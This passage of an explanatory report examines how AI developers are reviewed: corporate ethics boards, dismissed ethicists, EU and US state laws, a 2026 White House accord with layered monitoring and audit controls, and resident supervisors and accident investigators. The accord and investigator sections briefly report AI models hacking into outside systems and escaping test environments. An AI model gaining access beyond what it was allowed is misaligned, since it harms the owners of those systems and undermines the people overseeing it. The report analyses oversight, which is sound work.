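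In 2019 Microsoft created an Office of Responsible AI, which took over reviewing individual cases, while Aether continued to advise. Employees must refer a project to the office if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. By Microsoft's count, the office received more than 900 cases between 2019 and 2023, including close to 300 in 2023. After one review, Microsoft allowed only approved customers to use Custom Neural Voice, a product that imitates a person's speech. In 2022 it also withdrew tools meant to infer people's emotions from their faces.

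Microsoft's executives can overrule these reviewers. According to its published accounts from 2024, the company's president, Brad Smith, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, led a council above the office. Product teams have also bypassed a review. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board to approve major releases, but in late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of its Bing chatbot in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed it.

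Microsoft also had an Ethics and Society team, whose members worked directly with product designers and so came closest to embedded ethics. The team had about 30 members in 2020, but Microsoft cut it to seven in 2022 and disbanded it in March 2023, while hurrying to build OpenAI's models into its products. The company said it was still increasing its overall investment in responsible AI. Its central office continued to review cases but could not replace the team's daily contact with designers.

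Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council consists of senior staff. According to the company's 2025 account, the chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and the vice-president for responsibility, Helen King, co-chair it. Reviews take place at important points in a model's development, particularly before release. Employees outside the development team run some of the tests, using data the developers have not seen, and report the results to the council. This gives reviewers some distance from the people whose work they judge, although they all have the same employer.

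The council makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can reject. A separate AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, considers extreme risks from future systems. Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, both councils have a part in approving the company's response to dangerous capabilities. The best-documented case of internal review predates the present council. Before releasing the protein structures predicted by AlphaFold, DeepMind consulted more than 30 outside experts on matters such as biosecurity, and an internal committee reviewed the release. The public knows much less about models that the council delayed or changed.

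IBM's AI Ethics Board dates from 2018 and brings together senior staff from research, legal and business teams. Each business unit has a "focal point", an employee who looks out for risky projects, deals with the simpler ones and refers the rest to the board. A committee of more senior executives sits above the board. In 2020 IBM's chief executive announced in a letter to Congress that the company had stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition software, but outsiders cannot tell how far the board influenced him.

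The board was still operating in 2025–26, when Tech Ethics Lab's *2025-2026 Annual Report* listed Betsy Greytok, IBM's responsible technology officer, as the board's co-chair. The lab, based at the University of Notre Dame, also pairs academics with company staff. Ten Notre Dame faculty members worked with 15 IBM researchers on eleven projects about the ethics of language models, which ended in December 2025, for almost $300,000 in total. These were joint research projects, not reviews of IBM's products.

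These examples suggest that internal reviewers can sometimes stop a sale or restrict a product. But most of these accounts come from the companies, which have a reason to publicise the times they listened to reviewers. A count of the cases in which reviewers objected and executives went ahead would be more useful.

Studies of the staff who do this work are less encouraging. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) examines how product teams can block or enable the work of ethics professionals, and treats the relationship between them as central to whether principles change a product. Stanford HAI's *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023) reports that ethics teams lack resources and authority, and that their effectiveness is "spotty at best". The study behind it, by Sanna Ali and colleagues, found that frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships ethics staff relied on, and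 that people who raised concerns took considerable personal risks.

### When companies part with their reviewers

The main objection to internal review is that an employer can dismiss the reviewers. The best-known dispute concerns Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020, while Google was developing large language models, they and several co-authors wrote a paper on the risks of such models, including their energy use and the prejudices they absorb from their training text. A manager told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google's employees from it.

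Gebru asked who had objected and on what grounds, and wrote that if Google would not meet her conditions, she would arrange a date to leave. In December Google replied that it accepted her resignation, effective immediately. It also said that an email she had sent to a group of colleagues criticising its diversity efforts was inconsistent with what it expected of a manager. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

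Jeff Dean, then the head of Google's AI research, said that Gebru's team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before the deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that Google often approved papers at short notice. More than 2,000 employees signed a letter of protest.

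Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by taking confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell had reportedly been searching her own emails for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. She said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequality and about Gebru's dismissal.

Outsiders cannot settle every disputed fact, and Google could be right about both the late submission and the documents. But even by Google's account, managers at a company with a commercial interest in language models decided whether criticism of those models was good enough to publish, and neither woman could appeal to anyone independent of management. That would discourage other internal reviewers whichever side was right. McLennan and colleagues cite Gebru's departure as an example of the extreme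 differences in power that ethicists may face.

Twitter's ethics team, led by Rumman Chowdhury, was notably successful. In 2021 it tested the software that cropped photographs on the site. In comparisons between pairs of people, the software favoured women over men by 8 percentage points and white people over Black people by 4. Twitter published the results and largely stopped cropping photographs automatically. The team also helped show that Twitter's ranking system amplified right-leaning politicians more than left-leaning ones in six of the seven countries studied. Few outside boards have obtained and published evidence this specific.

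Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and about a week later dismissed roughly half of its 7,500 or so employees, including nearly all of the ethics team. He said the company was losing more than $4 million a day. Nothing shows that he singled the team out for its findings. But reviewers can also lose their jobs in general layoffs, so a rule that protects them only against retaliation would not have helped.

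Another problem is the departure of OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, who joined from Meta in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. She had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and had not yet been replaced, according to a Financial Times report by Rosner-Uddin and Criddle (2026), published in Arabic as *«الأخلاق» تقدم استقالتها من «أوبن إيه آي»*. Ramesh's English summary of the report, *OpenAI head of ethics Chloé Bakalar departs after brief tenure* (2026), says more definitely that OpenAI has no plans to replace her directly.

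Bakalar declined to comment, and her reasons for leaving are unknown. Several senior safety staff left around the same time, but this does not show they shared a motive. OpenAI said that ethics was not the responsibility of one person or team, and that several research teams considered it as they built models. Bakalar had similarly said at a conference that no AI company should have just one person as its ethical centre. Spreading the work can make a company less dependent on one employee, but only if somebody still has the time and authority to pursue an objection that the product teams would prefer to drop.

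### Protections for reviewers inside a company

Advocates of internal review reply that companies can keep reviewers close to the work without giving managers unchecked power over them. Internal auditors already have some protection. Under their profession's standards, the head of internal audit reports to the board of directors on the substance of the work and to senior management only on administrative matters. The board also approves that person's appointment and removal. European data protection law goes further in one respect by forbidding an organisation to dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job.

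An AI company could give its ethics reviewers a similar second reporting line and allow managers to dismiss them only with the directors' consent. It could also give reviewers the right to escalate a dispute past the managers to the directors and receive a written answer by a set date. This right is much more useful if the product launch has to wait for the answer.

At Google, such rules would have let Gebru put her case to the directors before losing her job. The directors might have backed the managers, but they would have had to hear both sides and take responsibility for the decision. This protection depends on the directors keeping their seats, so it would have done little at Twitter, where Musk removed the board and became the sole director.

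Other protections reduce what a reviewer can personally gain or lose. With a fixed term, the company cannot end the job early because of an unwelcome finding, and with a ban on owning company shares, the reviewer does not profit from a launch. An outside employer can guarantee the reviewer a post to return to. Rotating reviewers after a set period limits the time in which friendships and shared assumptions can develop.

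### A worked example

Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented company from earlier, borrows an ethicist named Nadia Brandt from a university for twelve months, an arrangement called a secondment. Brandt joins the team building a tutoring app for children. In her fifth month, she sees in some planning notes that the engineers have dropped a test of how the app responds when a child mentions abuse at home. The head of product says the test would delay the launch by six weeks and can wait for the next version.

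An outside board would probably never have heard about the test. Brandt did, but if she were an ordinary employee, the head of product might influence her bonus, promotion and job security. The table shows how each protection would change her position.

| Protection | Pressure it removes | Pressure that remains |
|---|---|---|
| The university employs her and guarantees her post | She will not lose her income if Larkfield sends her home | The university may want research money from Larkfield |
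| A fixed term that Larkfield cannot renew | She cannot win a second year by being agreeable | She may hope for a permanent job there |
| Larkfield can end the secondment early only with its directors' consent | The head of product cannot remove her | Her colleagues can stop inviting her to meetings |
| A second reporting line to the directors | Managers cannot hold back or rewrite her findings | The directors hear from the chief executive far more often |
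| A right to escalate, with the launch on hold until the directors answer | Managers cannot ignore her until the app is on sale | The directors may approve the launch anyway |
| No company shares or bonus | She gains nothing from an early launch | Her friends on the team may own shares |
| Rotation to a new ethicist after twelve months | Her loyalty to the team has less time to grow | A year is long enough to make friends |

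Further rules could deal with some of the remaining pressures. Larkfield could agree not to hire Brandt for two years after the secondment, and the university could pay her from a fund that Larkfield does not contribute to. Anyone who wants to withdraw her building pass or her access to the code should also need the directors' consent. Otherwise the head of product could keep her in her post but leave her with nothing to review.

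Some protections for independence, such as short terms, conflict with the reasons for having an inside reviewer. If Brandt needs three months to learn how Larkfield's systems work and whom to trust, that takes up a quarter of her one-year term, and her successor has to start again. A two-year term would halve that share but give her twice as long to absorb the company's outlook. Companies face the same choice with auditors, so research on auditor tenure can help set the length.

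Candour is harder to protect by contract. The engineers may have spoken freely to Brandt because they saw her as a colleague helping to improve the app. Once she reports the dropped test to the directors and delays the launch, the engineers may stop putting awkward facts in their planning notes. McLennan and colleagues keep ethicists out of governance partly to avoid this. Larkfield could have one ethicist advise the team in confidence and another review it, but the reviewer would then lose some of the informal knowledge that justified putting a reviewer inside the company.

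All these terms also need Larkfield's agreement, and it can refuse to take another ethicist when Brandt's year ends. The university could publicise the refusal but has no right to place her successor at Larkfield.

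## The case for review by public authority

If the law let a public agency post a supervisor at Larkfield, the agency would not need the company's agreement. It could send another supervisor when the first one's term ended, and a manager who cancelled the supervisor's building pass would be breaking the law. Supporters of public review think this matters more than anything a company can write into a charter. Any board or reviewer that a company accepts voluntarily depends on its consent, which the company can usually withdraw.

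### Why consent matters

A company consents to review when it sets up a board, when it renews the board's funding, and each time the board asks for documents. A well-drafted trust can make the board hard to abolish, and an endowment would largely remove the need to renew its funding. No charter can remove the need for the company's cooperation with requests for evidence, because a board needs employees to find the documents, explain them and mention things it did not know to ask about. Facebook faced no penalty for misleading the Oversight Board about the scale of its cross-check programme. A company that withheld evidence from an agency with legal powers would risk a fine, and an executive who lied to the agency might commit a crime.

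A company that dislikes the idea of an ethics board can also decline to have one, so voluntary review may miss the developers that need it most.

Anthropic's Trust and the Oversight Board both have members whom the company's managers cannot dismiss, so the claim that no voluntary body can be independent is too strong if taken literally. But neither body has guaranteed access to evidence that the company would rather withhold, so a trustee who is free to call a model dangerous may still be unable to find out whether it is.

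### The ethics-washing argument

Some critics worry more about a board's effect on politics than about what it can see. In *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation* (2018), the technology policy scholar Ben Wagner argued that companies and governments were turning to ethics as a softer alternative to law. A company that expects a new law can announce some principles and a board, then ask legislators to wait and see whether they work. Wagner also described "ethics shopping", in which an organisation chooses an ethical framework that permits what it already planned to do. It cannot choose human rights or data protection law in this way.

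Wagner did not want companies to abandon ethics. He proposed minimum conditions for taking an ethical commitment seriously:

- People outside the organisation take part early and regularly.
- An independent outside body oversees the commitment.
- The organisation explains how it reached its decisions.
- It applies a stable set of standards and can justify choosing them.
- It does not use ethics as a substitute for fundamental rights.
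- It states how its commitments relate to the law, and what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner does not require the outside body to be public, so his argument does not rule out every voluntary board. The Oversight Board meets most of his conditions. It publishes its reasons and refers to international human rights standards, and its charter covers what happens when a ruling would break the law. An advisory council that meets in private and publishes nothing would fail most of the conditions.

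Even a good board might delay legislation. Legislators have a better reason to leave the industry alone when a board works well than when they mistake a powerless one for real oversight, so better voluntary review could delay legislation more. This is hard to test because nobody can observe what a legislature would have done without the board.

The legal scholar Elettra Bietti defended some of the ethics work that Wagner's readers were inclined to reject. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), she accepts that companies use ethical language to avoid regulation, but objects to critics who equate ethics with corporate self-regulation. Moral philosophy is a way of examining reasons, and people need it to judge laws as well as companies. A legislator drafting an AI bill has to decide which harms count and how much risk the public should bear, and no existing statute can settle those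 questions. Bietti's defence covers only open inquiry, which excludes the much narrower work of ethicists who may ask how to make a product fairer but not whether the company should build it.

Together, the two authors give a usable test for ethics washing. The accusation is fair if a board lacks power or the freedom to question the company's plans. It is also fair if the board is stronger but the company offers it as a reason not to legislate. A company that accepts both a board and a law does not deserve the accusation.

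### What the law requires

By December 2026, the European Union and California had laws in force that relate to outside review of AI developers, and New York's was about to take effect. None of these laws lets a public authority station its own staff inside a company.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers must show that they comply, either by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 or by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

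Signatories promise to have qualified, independent outside evaluators test a model for systemic risk. The developer chooses the evaluators, and may go without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or if an early search finds nobody suitable. Evaluators should get enough access for their tests. Their available reports go to the Commission's AI Office, subject to confidentiality terms. The public gets a summary only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

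If a developer's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or if a model may pose systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand access, including to source code. Of the three arrangements, this is the only one in which someone other than the company can choose the reviewer.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires no outside review. An earlier draft required annual audits, but legislators removed that requirement. Large developers must publish a safety framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and disclosing how far outside evaluators took part. They may lawfully report that no outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act,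 as amended in 2026, largely follows California's law but creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, to oversee developers.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the reviewer? | The developer under the code; the Commission for its own evaluations | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants one |
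| What may the reviewer see? | Enough for the tests; the Commission can demand source code | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the developer allows |
| What must the public get? | Summaries, where systemic risk makes them necessary | The safety framework and a report on each new model | Much the same as in California |
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | No, from January 2027 |
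| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

SB 53 is stronger than the table suggests because a large developer must comply with its own published framework, and California's attorney general can seek a fine if it does not. If a developer promises an outside audit in its framework, that promise becomes enforceable. The developer can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

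### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the name follows an order Trump signed the same day, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. The company signatories were Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark Zuckerberg (Meta). By December the White House listed SpaceX, which had taken over xAI, in xAI's place. Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but Amazon did not sign.

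The text itself fits on one page under the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. It also ensures that models do not hack into systems or gain access to them in unintended ways.
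2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed tests in which their models reached outside systems. These recent disclosures prompted the words about hacking.

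The accord gave no dates at first. In October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence. On 3 December task force officials met the six companies, and the White House published the deadlines they had agreed.

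| What each company agreed to do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety-monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Say how and when it will introduce technical controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| "Aim to" convene the independent board committee, which will check compliance | End of January 2027 |

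These are deadlines for hiring people and holding meetings. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord lets each company hire its own auditor and decide the fee, and its third layer does not specify what evidence an auditor may demand. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, and none of the four layers requires the findings to be published. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, and one of them might hire the firm that designed its controls. Desai's own company sells AI assurance and would probably benefit from accreditation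 rules, but anyone can confirm these omissions by reading the accord.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements and sets no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called it "morally binding". A company that falsely told customers or investors it had an independent auditor might be liable for deceiving them, but one that admitted it had not yet hired an auditor would probably face only criticism. Amodei told reporters that the accord was "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" (both quoted in Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

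Even so, the accord commits developers to an outside audit, which neither state law does. A company could make this commitment enforceable in California by writing it into its SB 53 framework. That would be an easy way for signatories to show that they intend to honor the commitment.

### Speed, and the bill the Senate blocked

The main argument for voluntary terms is that companies can agree on and revise them faster than a legislature can pass a law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to update their standards as models improve, whereas a statute that named particular tests could be out of date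 within months. All six companies will have auditors about three months after signing if they keep to their dates.

Events in Congress that day seemed to support this view. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, sought unanimous consent for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, so a single objection was enough to stop it. According to Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*, the objection came from Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what the bill would have done:

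- An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls.
- Developers of frontier models would have to put safety plans in place and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release.
- They would report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

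Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the growing number of differing state laws, and said he was working with senators from both parties on a separate bill about catastrophic risks. Brian Schatz, a co-sponsor of Warner's bill, asked whether companies heading for the largest share sales in history would regulate themselves if doing so reduced their value.

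That morning, Everett and Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators might not introduce a joint bill before the November election. Two weeks earlier, negotiators had been discussing a legal duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and a clause overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

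However, the argument from speed is partly circular, because anyone who prefers voluntary terms can help to make statutes slow. Warner's bill failed because a senator opposed it, not because drafting took too long. SB 53 took effect only about a year after its introduction, though that was still slower than the accord.

The day's events are also some evidence on whether voluntary commitments displace law. Asked about legislation, the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, praised the industry's "statement of principles" and promised only further deliberation. That is close to what Wagner described. But the Senate talks had stalled before anyone signed, and Cruz gave other reasons for objecting, so the accord probably gave Congress an excuse more than it changed the outcome. The companies were also not united against regulation. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in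 mid-September that technology executives were asking for rules that Trump and Congress were in no hurry to write. The accord itself states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

### Resident public supervisors

A stronger proposal is for regulators to keep their own staff on site at AI companies, as they do in banking and nuclear power. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission posts resident inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant, and large American banks have dedicated teams of supervisors. The legal scholar Peter Wills considers this kind of supervision for AI in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). The mixed record of bank and nuclear inspectors shows how closeness to the companies they oversee affects their judgement.

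At an AI company, a resident supervisor might sit in on release decisions, read safety test logs and question engineers without a manager present. Suppose one had been at Larkfield when the engineers dropped the tutoring app's test about abuse at home. The supervisor could have noticed the change, as the seconded ethicist did. The supervisor's agency could then have ordered Larkfield to run the test, without relying on the directors to side with a visitor against the head of product.

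Review by a public authority is much more independent of the company than any voluntary arrangement in how reviewers are appointed, dismissed and paid. This can be true even when the industry covers the cost. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from fees on the companies it licenses, but Congress sets the rules for those fees, and a plant's owner cannot withhold payment after a bad inspection.

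Public authorities are often less open about their findings. American bank supervisors have far more power than the Oversight Board but explain their decisions far less fully. They keep their examination findings confidential, and a bank may not publish its own rating without permission, partly because bad news could start a run on deposits. An AI supervisor would see security weaknesses and trade secrets, so legislators might well impose similar secrecy. The public would then have to trust the agency's judgement without reading its reports.

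### Accident investigators

A supervisor that tries to prevent harm may still have approved the decision that caused it, so aviation also has separate investigators. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and serious accidents in other forms of transport. Congress made it fully independent of the Department of Transportation in the 1970s so that it could criticise the department and its aviation regulator as well as the airlines.

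Several of its rules would suit AI:

- It can demand documents and testimony by subpoena.
- It looks for the probable cause of an accident and does not assign legal liability. Nobody can use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which gives witnesses less reason to keep quiet.
- Manufacturers and airlines lend technical experts to the investigation, but their lawyers and insurers cannot take part, and the NTSB's staff write the analysis.
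- It publishes its findings and recommendations. It cannot enforce the recommendations, but the transport secretary must answer those addressed to the department within 90 days.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) depends on companies for technical knowledge but keeps control of the relationship. In AI, the company can normally cut off the reviewer. In 2024 the NTSB was investigating why a panel had blown off a Boeing airliner in flight. When Boeing discussed unpublished details with journalists, the NTSB cut off the company's access to the investigation's files. In its final report, the NTSB blamed Boeing's poor training and oversight of its workers, and also faulted the regulator.

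The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board on similar lines in 2016, and an outside investigation at OpenAI prompted new calls for compulsory access in 2026. The press now does some of this work. Basu notes that on the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A newspaper needs a willing source for such a story, but an investigator with a subpoena could demand the warnings and the replies.

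The comparison with aviation has limits. Everyone can see that an aircraft has crashed, but a company may be the only party to know that its model escaped a test environment, so an investigator would depend on companies having a duty to report incidents. SB 53 already requires developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, or within 24 hours where there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Investigating after the event works for aviation because investigators can use what they learn from one crash to make millions of later flights safer. For AI risks that could kill thousands of people at once, the useful investigations would be those of near misses.

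The United States has tried something similar for computer security with the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was modelled on the NTSB. In 2024 the board found that avoidable errors at Microsoft had let hackers linked to China read senior officials' email. It had no subpoena power, and some of its members worked for technology companies, yet its report criticised Microsoft severely. In January 2025, after a change of government, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all the board's members while they were examining Chinese intrusions into American telephone networks.

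### Expertise, misuse and capture of public reviewers

Few officials have trained a frontier model, and governments struggle to match the salaries of people who have. An agency that cannot follow the engineers' explanations will accept whatever they tell it. Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, has partly overcome this problem by recruiting researchers from leading AI companies. It tests models before release, but largely by agreement with the developers, because it cannot compel them to give it access. The European Commission has that legal power and can bring in outside experts when its own staff need help. A country could combine in-house expertise with compulsory access, though an agency that hires from the industry will employ people who may hope to go back.

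The danger that officials would misuse their access to a company's systems is harder to dismiss. They could look for users' private data, pass secrets to a favoured rival or punish a critic. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on how the military could use Claude. The official now in charge of the accord's task force also leads the country's intelligence agencies, which have their own reasons to want powerful models. A law could reduce the risk by giving the reviews to a civilian agency, allowing it to use evidence only for safety, and requiring a court's approval for the most intrusive searches. Even senators who disagreed with Cruz about Warner's bill might find his preference for "independent judges" useful here.

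Public reviewers can also be captured. Stigler and Kwak both wrote about government regulators, and a resident supervisor would work among the company's staff every day. Advocates can fairly reply that a company finds it harder to reward an official than a contractor it pays, and that legislators, courts and journalists can examine an agency's conduct. Separating the supervisor from the accident investigator also helps, because a captured supervisor would expect someone else to review its decisions.

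This protects the agencies from the company better than it protects them from politicians. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed Alvin Brown, the NTSB's vice-chair, before Brown's term ended. A president could do the same to an official at an AI agency, and a developer that wanted gentler supervision might have more success lobbying the president than befriending the inspector.

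## What happened to advisory boards at Google, DeepMind and Axon

An advisory board is the easiest kind of ethics board to set up, because it requires no new law or special class of shares and leaves the company in full control. It may still have influence, since executives might follow its advice to avoid a mistake or to avoid having to explain in public why they rejected it.

The best-known AI advisory boards were short-lived. DeepMind's health panel lasted less than three years, Google closed a council before it met, and most of Axon's board resigned after about four years. They ended for different reasons, and the members at DeepMind and Axon had some effect on their companies first.

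### DeepMind's secret board

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, in January 2014. Press reports said DeepMind's founders had insisted on an ethics board as a condition of the sale. Neither company published the members' names, and three years later journalists were still asking who they were.

Secrecy can help a board, because members may speak more freely if they never have to defend their advice in public, and lobbyists cannot approach people they cannot identify. But outsiders could not check whether this board's members held Google shares, how often they met or whether executives took their advice. The public could not answer any of the seven questions about the board, so outsiders cannot tell which decisions, if any, it influenced. The secrecy also gave patients little reason to trust DeepMind when the company began to handle hospital records the next year.

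### The DeepMind Health panel

In July 2015 DeepMind started work with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, on an app called Streams, which alerts doctors and nurses to possible acute kidney injury. The app used a standard National Health Service (NHS) formula and no machine learning. To test it, the Royal Free sent DeepMind the identifiable records of 1.6 million patients. In February 2016 DeepMind launched a health division and announced a panel of outside reviewers. Two months later New Scientist published a critical article about the records, and the records became the panel's most important subject.

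The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) had unusually free terms, which it described in its first annual report. The nine members signed a short pledge instead of an NDA and could talk to journalists whenever they liked. They elected their chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, and chose their own subjects. Their only obligation was to publish a report each year. Mustafa Suleyman, the DeepMind co-founder who picked them, wrote that the company needed people who would "yell at us". He admitted that its lawyers had taken some convincing about the NDA.

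Members of DeepMind's board took no pay, as a sign of their independence. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts, whom they could hire without its approval. When they spent £59,315, it agreed to cover the difference. Hetan Shah, then executive director of the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies with sensitive data should follow DeepMind's example.

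The members knew they could not judge software security themselves, so they asked three firms for quotations and hired First Base Technologies. Its analysts spent two weeks examining the app, its links with other software, the servers and the data centre. They found ten minor weaknesses and one of medium severity. For example, instead of asking users to log in regularly, the system kept an access token on the device, from which a skilled attacker could extract a user name. Other specialists assessed the medical value of each project. Ergonomics consultants found that clinicians could not use the touchscreen in surgical gloves.

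The panel also commissioned a legal opinion from Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve, who could read DeepMind's unredacted contracts. He concluded that DeepMind had only processed the records on the Royal Free's behalf, so the hospital was responsible for any breach of data protection law. He found no evidence that DeepMind had broken its contracts or breached confidence. But he thought the company had done too little to calm fears that Google would combine the records with its own data.

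The day before the panel published this in July 2017, Britain's Information Commissioner ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law by supplying the records. The two findings are consistent, but they show how a narrow remit can limit even a well-informed reviewer. The panel had no role in reviewing the hospital and did not discuss the transfer with it, so the panel could publish a mostly reassuring legal opinion about a transfer that the regulator found unlawful. DeepMind's response to the ruling was more self-critical, saying that the company had underestimated the rules around patient data and that "we got that wrong".

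The members may not have used all the freedom they had. No NDA or redaction right stopped them from asking DeepMind how its plans for the Royal Free had changed over time, but panel member Eileen Burbidge said they had not discussed this with the company, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data*.

DeepMind Health (2017) replied publicly to the panel's recommendations and set out what it would change. A year later, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) checked on its progress. The panel is therefore one of the few advisory boards whose effect outsiders can partly trace.

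| What the panel raised in 2017 | What it found by June 2018 |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses | DeepMind had dealt with them, though some further changes were still planned; the panel saw no need for another audit that year |
| Publishing future contracts with public bodies | DeepMind had put its new contracts with hospitals in Taunton and Yeovil on its website |
| Too little work with the public | The biggest improvement of the year, including a group of more than 50 patients and carers, though the group lacked diversity |
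| Poor explanation of its links with Google | Still a "very notable gap" |

DeepMind mostly took the advice that was easy to carry out. The panel's 2018 requests were harder to meet. It asked how the health division would make money, and whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, could order it to break its promises. The division had promised on its website that patient data would never be connected to Google accounts or services, yet a breast cancer project was going to use Google's cloud. The panel accepted that the cloud was secure but wanted DeepMind to explain what the promise meant. It also urged DeepMind to make its public commitments hold even after "a leadership change or decisions taken by their owners".

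Meanwhile the panel became slightly less independent. Huppert told Quartz that unpaid work had become unsustainable for some members, and DeepMind agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the same as a non-executive director in the NHS. DeepMind's head of applied AI got the final say on new members, and the panel agreed to give at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside its annual report. These changes probably mattered less than DeepMind's power to close the panel, because a notice requirement is much weaker than a right of approval and DeepMind had already chosen the first members.

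Dominic King, the head of DeepMind Health, wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018) that the reviewers' "robust challenges make us better". Five months later, on 13 November, he and two of DeepMind's founders announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) that the Streams team would join Google. They promised that hospitals would keep control of patient data but did not mention the review panel. Research Professional News reported that the move would also end the panel, which had recently appointed three new members.

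According to BIIA's *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*, DeepMind described the panel as "a governance structure for DeepMind Health as a UK entity" and said the division was joining something global. Medical Device Network later reported that Google had announced no plans to create a similar panel or publish its NHS contracts as DeepMind had.

The reviewers had asked whether a parent company could end DeepMind's voluntary commitments, and the closure showed that it could. A reorganisation is enough to explain the closure, so nothing here shows that Google wanted to silence the reviewers. The hospitals might have prevented the closure if their contracts had required an independent panel for as long as Streams held patient data. They could then have insisted on the same term before agreeing to deal with Google.

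### Google's external council

Four months later, on 26 March 2019, Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council. Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, described the plan in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). Eight members would meet four times that year to discuss hard questions, such as face recognition, under Google's AI principles, and Google would publish a summary. Futurism reported that the posts were unpaid.

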